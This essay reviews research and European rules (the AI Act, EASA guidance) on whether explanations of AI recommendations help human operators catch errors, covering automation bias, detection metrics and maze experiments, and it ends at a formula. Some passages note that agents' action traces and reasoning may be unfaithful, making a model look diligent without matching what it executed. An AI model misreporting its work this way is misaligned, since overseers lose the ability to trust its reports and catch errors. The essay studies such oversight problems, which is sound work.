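# Do explanations of AI recommendations help human operators catch errors? Requirements and evidence

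## What explanations are for and how error catching is measured

Decision-support systems recommend an action, such as a route, a diagnosis or a command to run, and a person accepts or rejects it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each made 200 such decisions about which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area. A program called the Recommender compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel and how easily an outsider could spot them, allowing for rain and other conditions on the way, and recommended Plan A. The student had 25 seconds to agree or choose Plan B. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions, and the students did not know which. For half of the decisions, a display showed how the Recommender had arrived at its advice.

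That display is an explanation: information, given with a recommendation, about why the system made it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually use the term "transparency" for showing operators a system's goals, reasoning and projected outcomes. Laws and standards often call for the person to be able to understand the advice, on the assumption that someone who understands it will notice when it is wrong. Testing that assumption takes three measurements: whether people accept more good advice, whether they reject more bad advice, and how long they take. Acceptance of good advice can improve a good deal while rejection of bad advice does not change, and the usual summary figures don't show this.

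### What explanations are for

Catching errors is one of several reasons to explain a machine's output. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list five purposes: getting people to adopt a system, justifying single decisions, exposing faulty reasoning while someone can still correct it, improving the model, and long-term learning by everyone involved. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), an overview of the field, adds accountability, since an explanation can help establish after a disaster why the model decided as it did. For the person who has to act on the advice, the aims are catching errors, trusting the system to the right degree, being willing to use it, learning the job, and answering for the decision afterwards. An explanation can serve one of these aims well and another badly.

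*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, correct three times in four, recommended an answer. Its explanations showed either four other plates that it counted as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People caught more of the AI's errors with the example plates, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. A designer who had asked users which version they liked would therefore have picked the one that helped them catch fewer errors. Other participants predicted what the AI would decide, which is a common test of whether people understand a system. Their preference went the other way, so that test would not have warned the designer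 either.

Explanations also do not reliably increase acceptance. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, notes that they may raise trust in particular contexts but that this effect is not guaranteed.

Setting trust at the right level is harder still, because people need some way to learn how good the adviser is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants talked repeatedly with an AI adviser that argued for an answer. They matched their reliance to its quality only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The vehicle operators did get feedback after each mission, but many real operators learn whether the advice they took was correct only months later,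 or never.

Explanations used for teaching or accountability have still other requirements. An explanation may improve a trainee's judgement within a month without helping with the current case. Investigators need a complete record to reconstruct an accident, and that record may be far too long to read in 25 seconds.

### The main forms, and what makes one faithful

A feature-based explanation shows which inputs most influenced the output. For a refused loan, it might name income and time in the current job, with a number for the weight of each. Usually a second algorithm calculates these numbers after the model has decided. Martens and colleagues point out that one widely used method, the approximate form of SHAP, can name different features as important when run twice on the same case. For images, a saliency map similarly highlights the regions that influenced the output, such as a patch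 of skin in a photograph of a mole.

Displayed calculations go further by showing the working. In the vehicle task, the operator saw three bar graphs, one per criterion. Above each bar was a symbol for every condition the Recommender had taken into account, with the amount added or subtracted for it. Stated confidence gives much less information. Half the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which their training had defined as 90% and 60%. This gives the operator a reason to check some missions more closely, but doesn't indicate what to look for.

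Language models can supply written reasons, a prose argument for the answer. Some also generate a long reasoning trace before answering, but the large companies mostly show users only a summary of it. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can leave an action trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did, often with its stated reasons. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that such an account may only make the model look diligent and may not match any log of what it executed.

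That warning concerns faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit system that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it. The applicant may find this reason sensible even though it played no part in the decision. The problem is general for written reasons. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that reasoning traces do not faithfully represent the model's computation and can lead to a correct answer without meaning anything to a reader. People do not easily tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Buçinca and colleagues mention an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful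 ones that revealed the bias.

Faithfulness matters for error catching because a faithful explanation of bad advice contains the mistake. When the Recommender overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, its graph lacked the rain symbol shown on the map. A fluent paragraph in favour of Plan A could have mentioned the rain and still recommended the wrong vehicle. Even with the graph, though, the operator has to notice that the symbol is missing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists noticing the relevant cue first among the preconditions of successful monitoring. Whether people look for it may depend on how much time and effort checking takes.

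A faithful explanation also describes how the model reached its output, not whether the output is correct. It can accurately identify the dark patch in an X-ray that led the model to a diagnosis even when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Automation bias

The best-known obstacle to checking is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults as well as flying the aircraft. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a NASA study, examined how this affected decisions and what might counteract the bias. In a later experiment with pilots of "glass cockpits", in which electronic screens replace most of the dials, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic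 replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not signal it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges never did. When the aid stayed silent on six events, these students responded correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times out of six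 on average. Yet the group with the aid did better over all 100 events, at 89% against 84%, because the aid was right so often that its help on ordinary events outweighed the errors it induced.

The discussion below mostly leaves out omission errors, because they involve no recommendation for the operator to reject. Commission errors occur when operators accept wrong advice, and explanations should reduce them if the usual assumption holds.

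### Four outcomes and two formulas

Once a recommendation is on the screen, the person's answer has one of four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Two rates describe the whole table. H is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The correct rejection rate, 1 − F, is the most direct measure of error catching.

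Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating oversight as a problem for signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that describes how people tell a signal from noise. The theory turns H and F into two other numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong. It is zero when they accept right and wrong advice equally often, even if they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. Agreement bias, c, measures how willing they are to accept advice in general. It is zero when they accept right advice as often as they reject wrong advice, and it falls below zero as they become more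 willing to agree.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same convention, but some papers count rejecting an error as the "hit". This leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so a negative c in Chen and colleagues means readiness to reject. Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which the overseers were language models and not people, also shows why readiness to reject should be measured separately. With more detailed traces, detection of planted errors stayed close to 100%, but the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

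### A worked example

Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong. Without explanations, the operator accepts 60 of the 75 and rejects 15 of the 25, so H is 0.80, F is 0.40, and overall accuracy is 75%. With explanations, the operator accepts 68 of the 75 and again rejects 15 of the 25. Accuracy rises to 83%, d′ rises from about 1.10 to 1.57, and c drops from about −0.29 to −0.53. Most evaluations would report a success, even though the operator catches no more errors than before.

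These two results are the first rows below. The other two rows are further inventions, for comparison.

| | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 15 | 75% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| With explanations | 68 | 15 | 83% | 1.57 | −0.53 |
| A sharper checker | 60 | 23 | 83% | 2.25 | 0.28 |
| A readier accepter | 72 | 13 | 85% | 1.80 | −0.85 |

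Overall accuracy cannot distinguish the operator with explanations from the sharper checker, who lets through two errors instead of ten. Someone who accepts everything unread also scores 75%, the same as the operator without explanations who caught 15 mistakes. If advice is right with probability p, a person who accepts a share A of it at random is correct with probability Ap + (1 − A)(1 − p). At p = 0.75, every ten extra percentage points of blind acceptance therefore add five points of accuracy. Overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of error catching as the system improves. If only two recommendations in 100 are wrong, catching both instead of neither raises accuracy by just two points.

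Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that explanations and other interventions can improve decisions merely by getting people to follow more advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow advice from how well they interpret the situation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because they measured reliance objectively. The measures varied, with 16 experiments measuring accuracy, 13 over-reliance and eight under-reliance.

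Sensitivity is a better measure than accuracy, but d′ rises whenever H goes up or F goes down, and d′ alone doesn't show which changed. The operator who accepts more readily has a much higher d′ than the operator without explanations but catches two fewer errors. Reporting c as well solves the problem, because readers can then calculate F, and so the correct rejection rate, from z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Publishing that rate directly is easier. The published results of the vehicle experiment include it, and they resemble the invented results. When the calculations were displayed, H, d′ and trust went up, c went down, and correct rejection did not change.

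In a study by Palod and colleagues, two groups had the same overall accuracy but differed in how often they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The participants were high-school graduates, about 25 per condition, who judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning trace and people who saw arguments for and against the answer both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The first group accepted 76% of the right answers and rejected about 45% of the wrong ones, the latter calculated from the published figures. The second group accepted 68% of the right answers and rejected 53% of the wrong ones. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and rejected 47% of the wrong ones.

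In Palod and colleagues' data, the trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the two-sided arguments did. The measure of that ability, d′, is about 0.58 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided arguments, compared with 0.19 with the bare answer. These numbers do not quite support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments truly improved it. The two formats differ mainly in how readily people agreed with the AI. That is still a good reason for someone whose job is to stop errors to prefer the two-sided version, though a difference of eight percentage points between groups this small could be due to chance.

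Their headline measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This measure, too, can fall even though no more errors are caught. In the worked example, it falls from 10 in 70 to 10 in 78.

Trust ratings are a less direct measure of error catching than any of these, because trust is an attitude to the whole system and catching an error is an action in a single case. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people short of time may rely on a system they distrust. High trust can also go with less checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more followed its advice more and used the underlying evidence less (a modest correlation of −0.29). Self-rated confidence is also a poor measure of error catching. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent and were often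 highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

The correct rejection rate is based on few cases. If an operator catches 15 of 25 errors, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. An experiment that finds no change in error catching may therefore have been too small to detect one. Time also needs to be measured separately, and it matters which decisions are counted. The vehicle experiment averaged decision times over correct decisions only, so its figures leave out how long people looked at bad advice before accepting it.

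Accepting correct advice counts towards H even if the person had already reached the same answer unaided. Berger and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which people's own judgement differed from the AI's, using ten datasets on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first view, so they avoided most bad advice but also rejected much of the good advice. Four of the datasets also included explained advice, in 16 variants, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how the explanations affected d′ or c.

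## What European law requires: the AI Act and the aviation rules

European law assumes that understanding an AI system helps people catch its errors. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, bans some AI practices and allows "high-risk" systems only if they meet detailed requirements. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a loan or a job, and AI that certain products depend on for safety. The Act gives some duties to the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or hospital. Aviation has its own legislation, under which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has turned the general duty into a list of engineering objectives.

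### Who is owed an explanation

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous and the arrangements for human oversight. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that capability. Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation for each recommendation. A credit-scoring system with a good manual might well comply even if it gave the loan officer no reasons for a particular applicant's low score.

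Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act requires all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

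Making overseers aware of automation bias is much easier than getting them to resist it. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A warning in the manual or an hour of training could make overseers aware of the bias without raising their correct rejection rate. The Act prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from street cameras. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

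Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, such as a bank or hospital. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about individuals, the deployer must in many cases tell them it is being used.

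Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the human operator. If a bank refuses a loan based on a high-risk system's output, an applicant who believes this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank. These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure such as electricity supply.

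The loan officer therefore needs some way to judge the score before acting on it, while the applicant is entitled to an explanation after the bank has decided, and can use it to complain or to apply again. An explanation that is useful to the applicant, such as "your income was too low for this amount", may not help the officer notice that the system took the income from the wrong field. A bank could comply fully with Article 86 without its officers catching any more errors.

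### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Press reports have given conflicting dates for the rules, but the regulation sets the new date according to the kind of system.

| System | When Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
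| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly; the machinery rules must reflect the requirements for high-risk systems by 2 August 2028 |
| Aviation, including air traffic management | Not directly; new aviation rules must take Articles 8 to 15 into account, with no deadline |
| Systems already on the market when the rules start | Only after a significant change of design |
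| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems could matter more than the postponement. It covers every unit of a model if the provider lawfully sold the first one before the deadline. A company that launches a credit-scoring product in November 2027 could still sell it unchanged to private banks in 2032, and neither the company nor the banks would have any of these duties.

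On a literal reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

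The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Many recommenders are close to this boundary. A program that suggests which machine to service first to save money would probably not count, but one that warns of a cracked brake would. For regulated products, the Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14 where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

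Training requirements are weaker too. The Act's duty to promote AI literacy among staff has applied since February 2025. As amended, it requires organisations to support the development of that literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 is stricter because it requires competent overseers, but it does not yet apply.

### How EASA divides up the problem

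The AI Act requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account whenever it writes new aviation rules. These requirements include Articles 13 and 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. EASA began work on them before the Act became law. In 2021, its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* separated the explanations that developers need from those that pilots and controllers need. The fullest version of this guidance is the March 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

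The guidance sorts systems by their authority. At Level 1, people make every decision and carry out every action. Level 1A systems only improve the information people are given, while Level 1B systems help them choose, for instance by proposing a diversion route. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions under a person's full oversight. It follows a fixed division of tasks at Level 2A, and at Level 2B it can negotiate and share tasks like a virtual co-pilot. Level 3 systems have full authority, and a person can still step in at Level 3A but nobody is involved at Level 3B. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) added a Level 0 for automation that processes information without a link to decisions.

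The level determines whether operators get an explanation. EASA considers the existing rules for displays sufficient at Level 1A, and its objectives for explanations start at Level 1B. One of its examples of Level 1A is a conflict probe, a program that checks whether aircraft will come too close to each other, with AI used to analyse their climb. A wrong prediction from such a probe could mislead an air traffic controller as badly as a wrong recommendation, but the controller would not be entitled to an explanation.

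EASA divides explanations by audience. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about the model's inner workings, for reasons that include finding errors, exposing bias and reconstructing what happened. For operators, EASA's reasons are to build trust, help them anticipate what the system will do and help them understand its decisions. EASA does not list catching wrong recommendations among these reasons, although one of its objectives does cover this.

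That objective concerns relevance. An explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests what it might contain:

- the goal of the recommendation and any trade-off behind it, for example between cost and risk
- the circumstances the system considered, and where its data came from
- the steps of its reasoning, or the weight it gave to each factor
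- the assumptions and context of its training

EASA wants the level of detail in an explanation to fit the task, the urgency, and the operator's expertise and trust in the system. Long explanations take effort to absorb, and very short ones may leave the operator without enough understanding. An operator who trusts the system "might accept an explanation with fewer details", while a distrustful one may ask for more. Adjusting detail to trust makes sense for smooth cooperation, but it seems backwards for catching errors, because operators who trust a faulty system most need a reason to look again. In *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checkers who trusted their system more already used the evidence less.

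The timing of an explanation should suit the urgency of the situation, and operators should be able to request an explanation or more detail. When time is very short, EASA sees no benefit in explaining anything in real time, and the explanation can come afterwards, too late to help anyone reject the recommendation. In these cases, the operator has to rely on what EASA calls "latent explainability", the knowledge of how the system works that people acquire in training.

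Companies must also ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA does not define "valid" here, but an unfaithful explanation could hardly qualify. EASA suggests ways to show compliance with the objectives on relevance, detail and timing, but not with this one. Two further objectives deal with conditions the system was not designed for. Operators must receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act, and their training must cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar inputs.

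### An imagined conflict warning

Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 35,000 feet. Aircraft B is at 31,000 feet and climbing to the same height, and their paths will cross in four minutes. An AI system warns the controller of the conflict and recommends that B continue climbing to 37,000 feet to pass above A. The controller decides and gives the instruction by radio, so this is a Level 1B system. If the system itself sent the instruction to the aircraft, under the controller's oversight, it would be at Level 2.

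The recommendation is wrong because it is based on B climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, which would take it to 37,000 feet in three minutes. B is heavy today and climbs at only 1,200 feet per minute. After four minutes it will have gained 4,800 feet and will be 800 feet above A, which is less than the usual minimum of 1,000.

Several explanations could seem acceptable. "B will be well above A when their paths cross" is short, clear and related to the task, but it repeats the system's mistake. A list of the most influential factors, with B's climb rate at the top, would be accurate and would direct the controller's attention to the right place, but the controller would still have to find out what rate the system had used. It would be more useful to show the assumed 2,000 feet per minute beside the 1,200 that radar measures. Better still, the display could state that the plan works only if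 B climbs at 1,250 feet per minute or more, since B must gain 5,000 feet in four minutes. The controller could then check the recommendation by comparing the required rate with the measured one.

The other objectives determine how the system should present this. With four minutes left, the comparison should appear with the recommendation and take up one line. A drawing of the predicted climb could be available on request. Validity requires the 2,000 on the display to be the figure the system used. If a neural network predicted the climb from the weather and the type of aircraft, but a separate program produced a typical rate for the display, the controller would be checking the wrong number. If the training data included few aircraft like B, the system should warn the controller about that as well.

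If the paths crossed in 40 seconds, EASA's guidance would allow the system to give its reasons afterwards. The trials with uncrewed vehicles provide some evidence on whether operators can use an explanation under that kind of time pressure.

### From guidance to binding rules

The concept paper is not law, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still affect what companies build. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will at first accept no AI component that needs either of the two highest software assurance levels in air traffic management. It would therefore probably not accept an AI conflict warning on which safety critically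 depended.

Existing European design rules protect air traffic controllers less than pilots. Specifications for large aeroplanes require cockpits designed to help crews avoid and manage errors. EASA found no requirement to consider human factors in the design of air traffic management equipment. Providers must assess the safety of a change, including its effects on people, but they don't have to study how a controller will use a display.

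EASA's first formal proposal for AI is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, quotes the agency as saying that explanations in operation should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. EASA's slides on the proposal classify over-reliance under human factors.

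In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aviation. It also points out that a system that reaches the limits of its domain may invent a solution without alerting the user. Asking the system for its reasons would be a poor defence against this, because the reasons could also be invented.

NPA 2025-07 is generic, and it needs a second proposal to connect it to the regulations for aircraft, air traffic management and other areas. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency promised this second proposal for 2026, but it seems not to have appeared. The agency's September paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists its recent work on AI without mentioning it. Of the first two numbered proposals of 2026, NPA 2026-01 updates the rules for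 aerodromes, as EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* shows, and EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026) concerns environmental protection.

In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper, extending the guidance to Level 3 and to more AI techniques. It took comments until 12 August. Controllers therefore have detailed guidance on the explanations they should receive, but no binding aviation rule specifically entitles them to one.

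### Whether people can do what the rules expect

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argued that rules of this kind depend on people being able to judge whether an algorithm's advice is right, which they mostly cannot do. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms and compared the oversight they called for with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations do not reliably help them tell the two apart.

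Green's second argument is that when a policy assumes a person will catch errors, an agency can use a faulty algorithm and point to that person as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker who had little chance of noticing the error. Green would therefore require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using the algorithm.

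The best reply is that Article 14 also makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. Oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including accuracy and robustness, so an overseer who catches some of the remaining errors may be worth having even if many get through. Oversight can also work, since the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets mostly kept their own correct answers when the AI contradicted them. EASA accepts much of Green's case. It writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

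This reply counters the claim that oversight is useless, but it does less to answer the second argument. Someone still has to measure whether a particular overseer catches enough errors to justify a particular system. This matters because the same EASA paper suggests that some AI tools may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. That is reasonable when the verification is real, but if a tired engineer approves 200 outputs in an afternoon, the company has avoided qualification by relying on a check that may not work.

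### Whether the rules require evidence

None of the four articles of the AI Act expressly requires evidence that explanations help operators catch errors. The accuracy figures in the instructions for use describe the system without its operator. Providers must document an assessment of their oversight measures, including the technical means that help deployers interpret the output, but this could be a written argument with no experimental evidence. A strict authority might insist on more than that, because the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they have set in advance, and a trial with users could test whether a system can be "effectively" overseen. The standards still in preparation and the Commission's guidelines on Articles 13, 14 and 26 could also specify such a trial.

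EASA's relevance objective comes closest to requiring evidence, because an explanation fails it if it doesn't help people assess a recommendation. But EASA's objectives for explanations in operation don't set a rate at which operators must reject wrong recommendations, or require a comparison with operators who see the recommendation alone. The measurable indicators that the agency described to Halldale for NPA 2025-07 are meant to detect deviations in the AI system's performance, and they don't include how well operators catch errors. The American rule for clinical software also relies on the user's ability to review the basis of a recommendation.

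In a simple test of the conflict warning, controllers would handle simulated traffic with and without the comparison of climb rates, and some of the recommendations would be wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of wrong recommendations that controllers reject, the company would need about 80 wrong recommendations in each condition, and more if the same few controllers judged all of them. If the real system were wrong once in 50 times, it would take about 4,000 recommendations per condition to get 80 errors in ordinary operation, so the company would have to plant the errors in a simulator.

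## The maze experiments: explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations can make people accept more of an AI's advice, whether or not it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this in experiments with 1,626 people recruited online. In earlier studies that reported better decisions with explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one of them, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their scores.

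Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in the American law-school admission test (LSAT). The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the questions. Everyone with an AI adviser saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that had counted most towards the AI's answer. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a sentence or two supporting the AI's recommendation, even when it was wrong.

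On the beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy when they saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations for the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right, but reduced it on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. People agreed with the AI more readily, but there was little sign that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

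The highlights added so little partly because people who looked at the confidence figure already knew where nearly all the errors were. In each set of reviews, the AI was wrong about seven of the 25 on which it was least confident and only one of the 25 on which it was most confident. Among people who mentioned using the highlights, 27% of those reading beer reviews and 32% of those reading book reviews used them mainly to read faster. Someone who skims the highlighted praise at the start of a review can easily miss a complaint at the end.

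### The mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the choice of tasks explained the earlier results. A beer review takes so little effort to judge that nobody needs help, and checking an argument for an LSAT answer takes about as much thought as answering the question. They chose mazes so that they could vary the effort of solving and the effort of checking separately. Their five experiments involved 731 people.

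Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct, and an AI suggested an exit. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong, and they set its accuracy at 80%. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 83.5%. Easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. After practice with feedback, participants did either 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with a wrong suggestion, or 15 hard ones, three of them with a wrong suggestion. They got no feedback on these mazes.

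The explanation was the route from the start to the suggested exit. The route was valid when the suggestion was right and went through a wall when it was wrong. The researchers tested four ways of showing the route on the hard mazes and compared the results with those of 85 people who saw only the suggestion.

| Explanation | What people saw when the suggestion was wrong | People | Over-reliance compared with no explanation |
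|---|---|---|---|
| Written directions | "Left, up, right" and so on, with a step through a wall | 85 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route | A line to the exit that crossed a wall | 85 | Lower |
| Route that stops | A line that ended where it met the wall | 16 | Lower |
| Two-colour route | A line that turned blue after the wall | 15 | Zero |

The written directions and the highlighted line described the same route, so the difference must come from how hard they were to follow. Maze difficulty also mattered. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimate that highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 1.74 on hard mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) and by close to zero on easy ones. The scale appears to be log-odds, on which a reduction of 1.74 would take someone from accepting half of the wrong suggestions to accepting about 15%.

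On medium mazes, the estimate was 0.92 with an interval from −0.31 to 2.08, which is compatible with no reduction or a large one. Highlighting clearly beat written directions on those mazes, however. The benefit probably grows with difficulty, but the experiments demonstrate it only for hard mazes with an explanation that made the error easy to see.

The zero for the two-colour route is based on only 45 relevant decisions, from fifteen people with three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could be as high as 6% even if every decision were independent. A more serious problem is that a program able to turn the line blue after the wall has already detected the mistake, so it should not be recommending that exit. The ordinary highlighted route is a fairer test, because the person has to spot the crossing.

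Highlighting also raised overall accuracy on the hard mazes. The paper does not separately report how many correct suggestions people accepted or how long they took, so it answers only one of the three questions about explanations, the one about rejecting bad advice.

### What people would give up for an explanation

Two further experiments tested whether people were choosing how much effort to make. In one, 114 people did hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, which would not happen if they could not help being careless.

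The other experiment measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with the suggestion and an explanation, for fewer credits. The explained maze initially paid 50 credits, and its pay then moved up or down according to their choice. After five choices, the final offer indicated how much they would give up. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

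These sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents on medium mazes and five cents on easy ones. A 2023 news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, describes the alternative as doing the maze alone, but the paper's diagram shows the AI's suggestion in both offers. The results show that people value an explanation that saves them work, but not that they use it to catch errors, because someone who wanted to finish quickly might also pay for it.

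### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people compare the effort of checking advice with what they expect to gain by checking, and accept the advice unchecked if the effort is greater. The paper describes this in words, but it can be written as a simple inequality. Let q be the chance, as the person sees it, that the advice is wrong, and B the value to them of avoiding a wrong answer. S is the effort of solving the task alone, and V is the effort of verifying the advice with the help of the explanation.

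Without an explanation, the person checks only if S is less than qB. With one, they check if V is less than qB. An explanation therefore produces a check that would not otherwise have happened only when

V < qB < S

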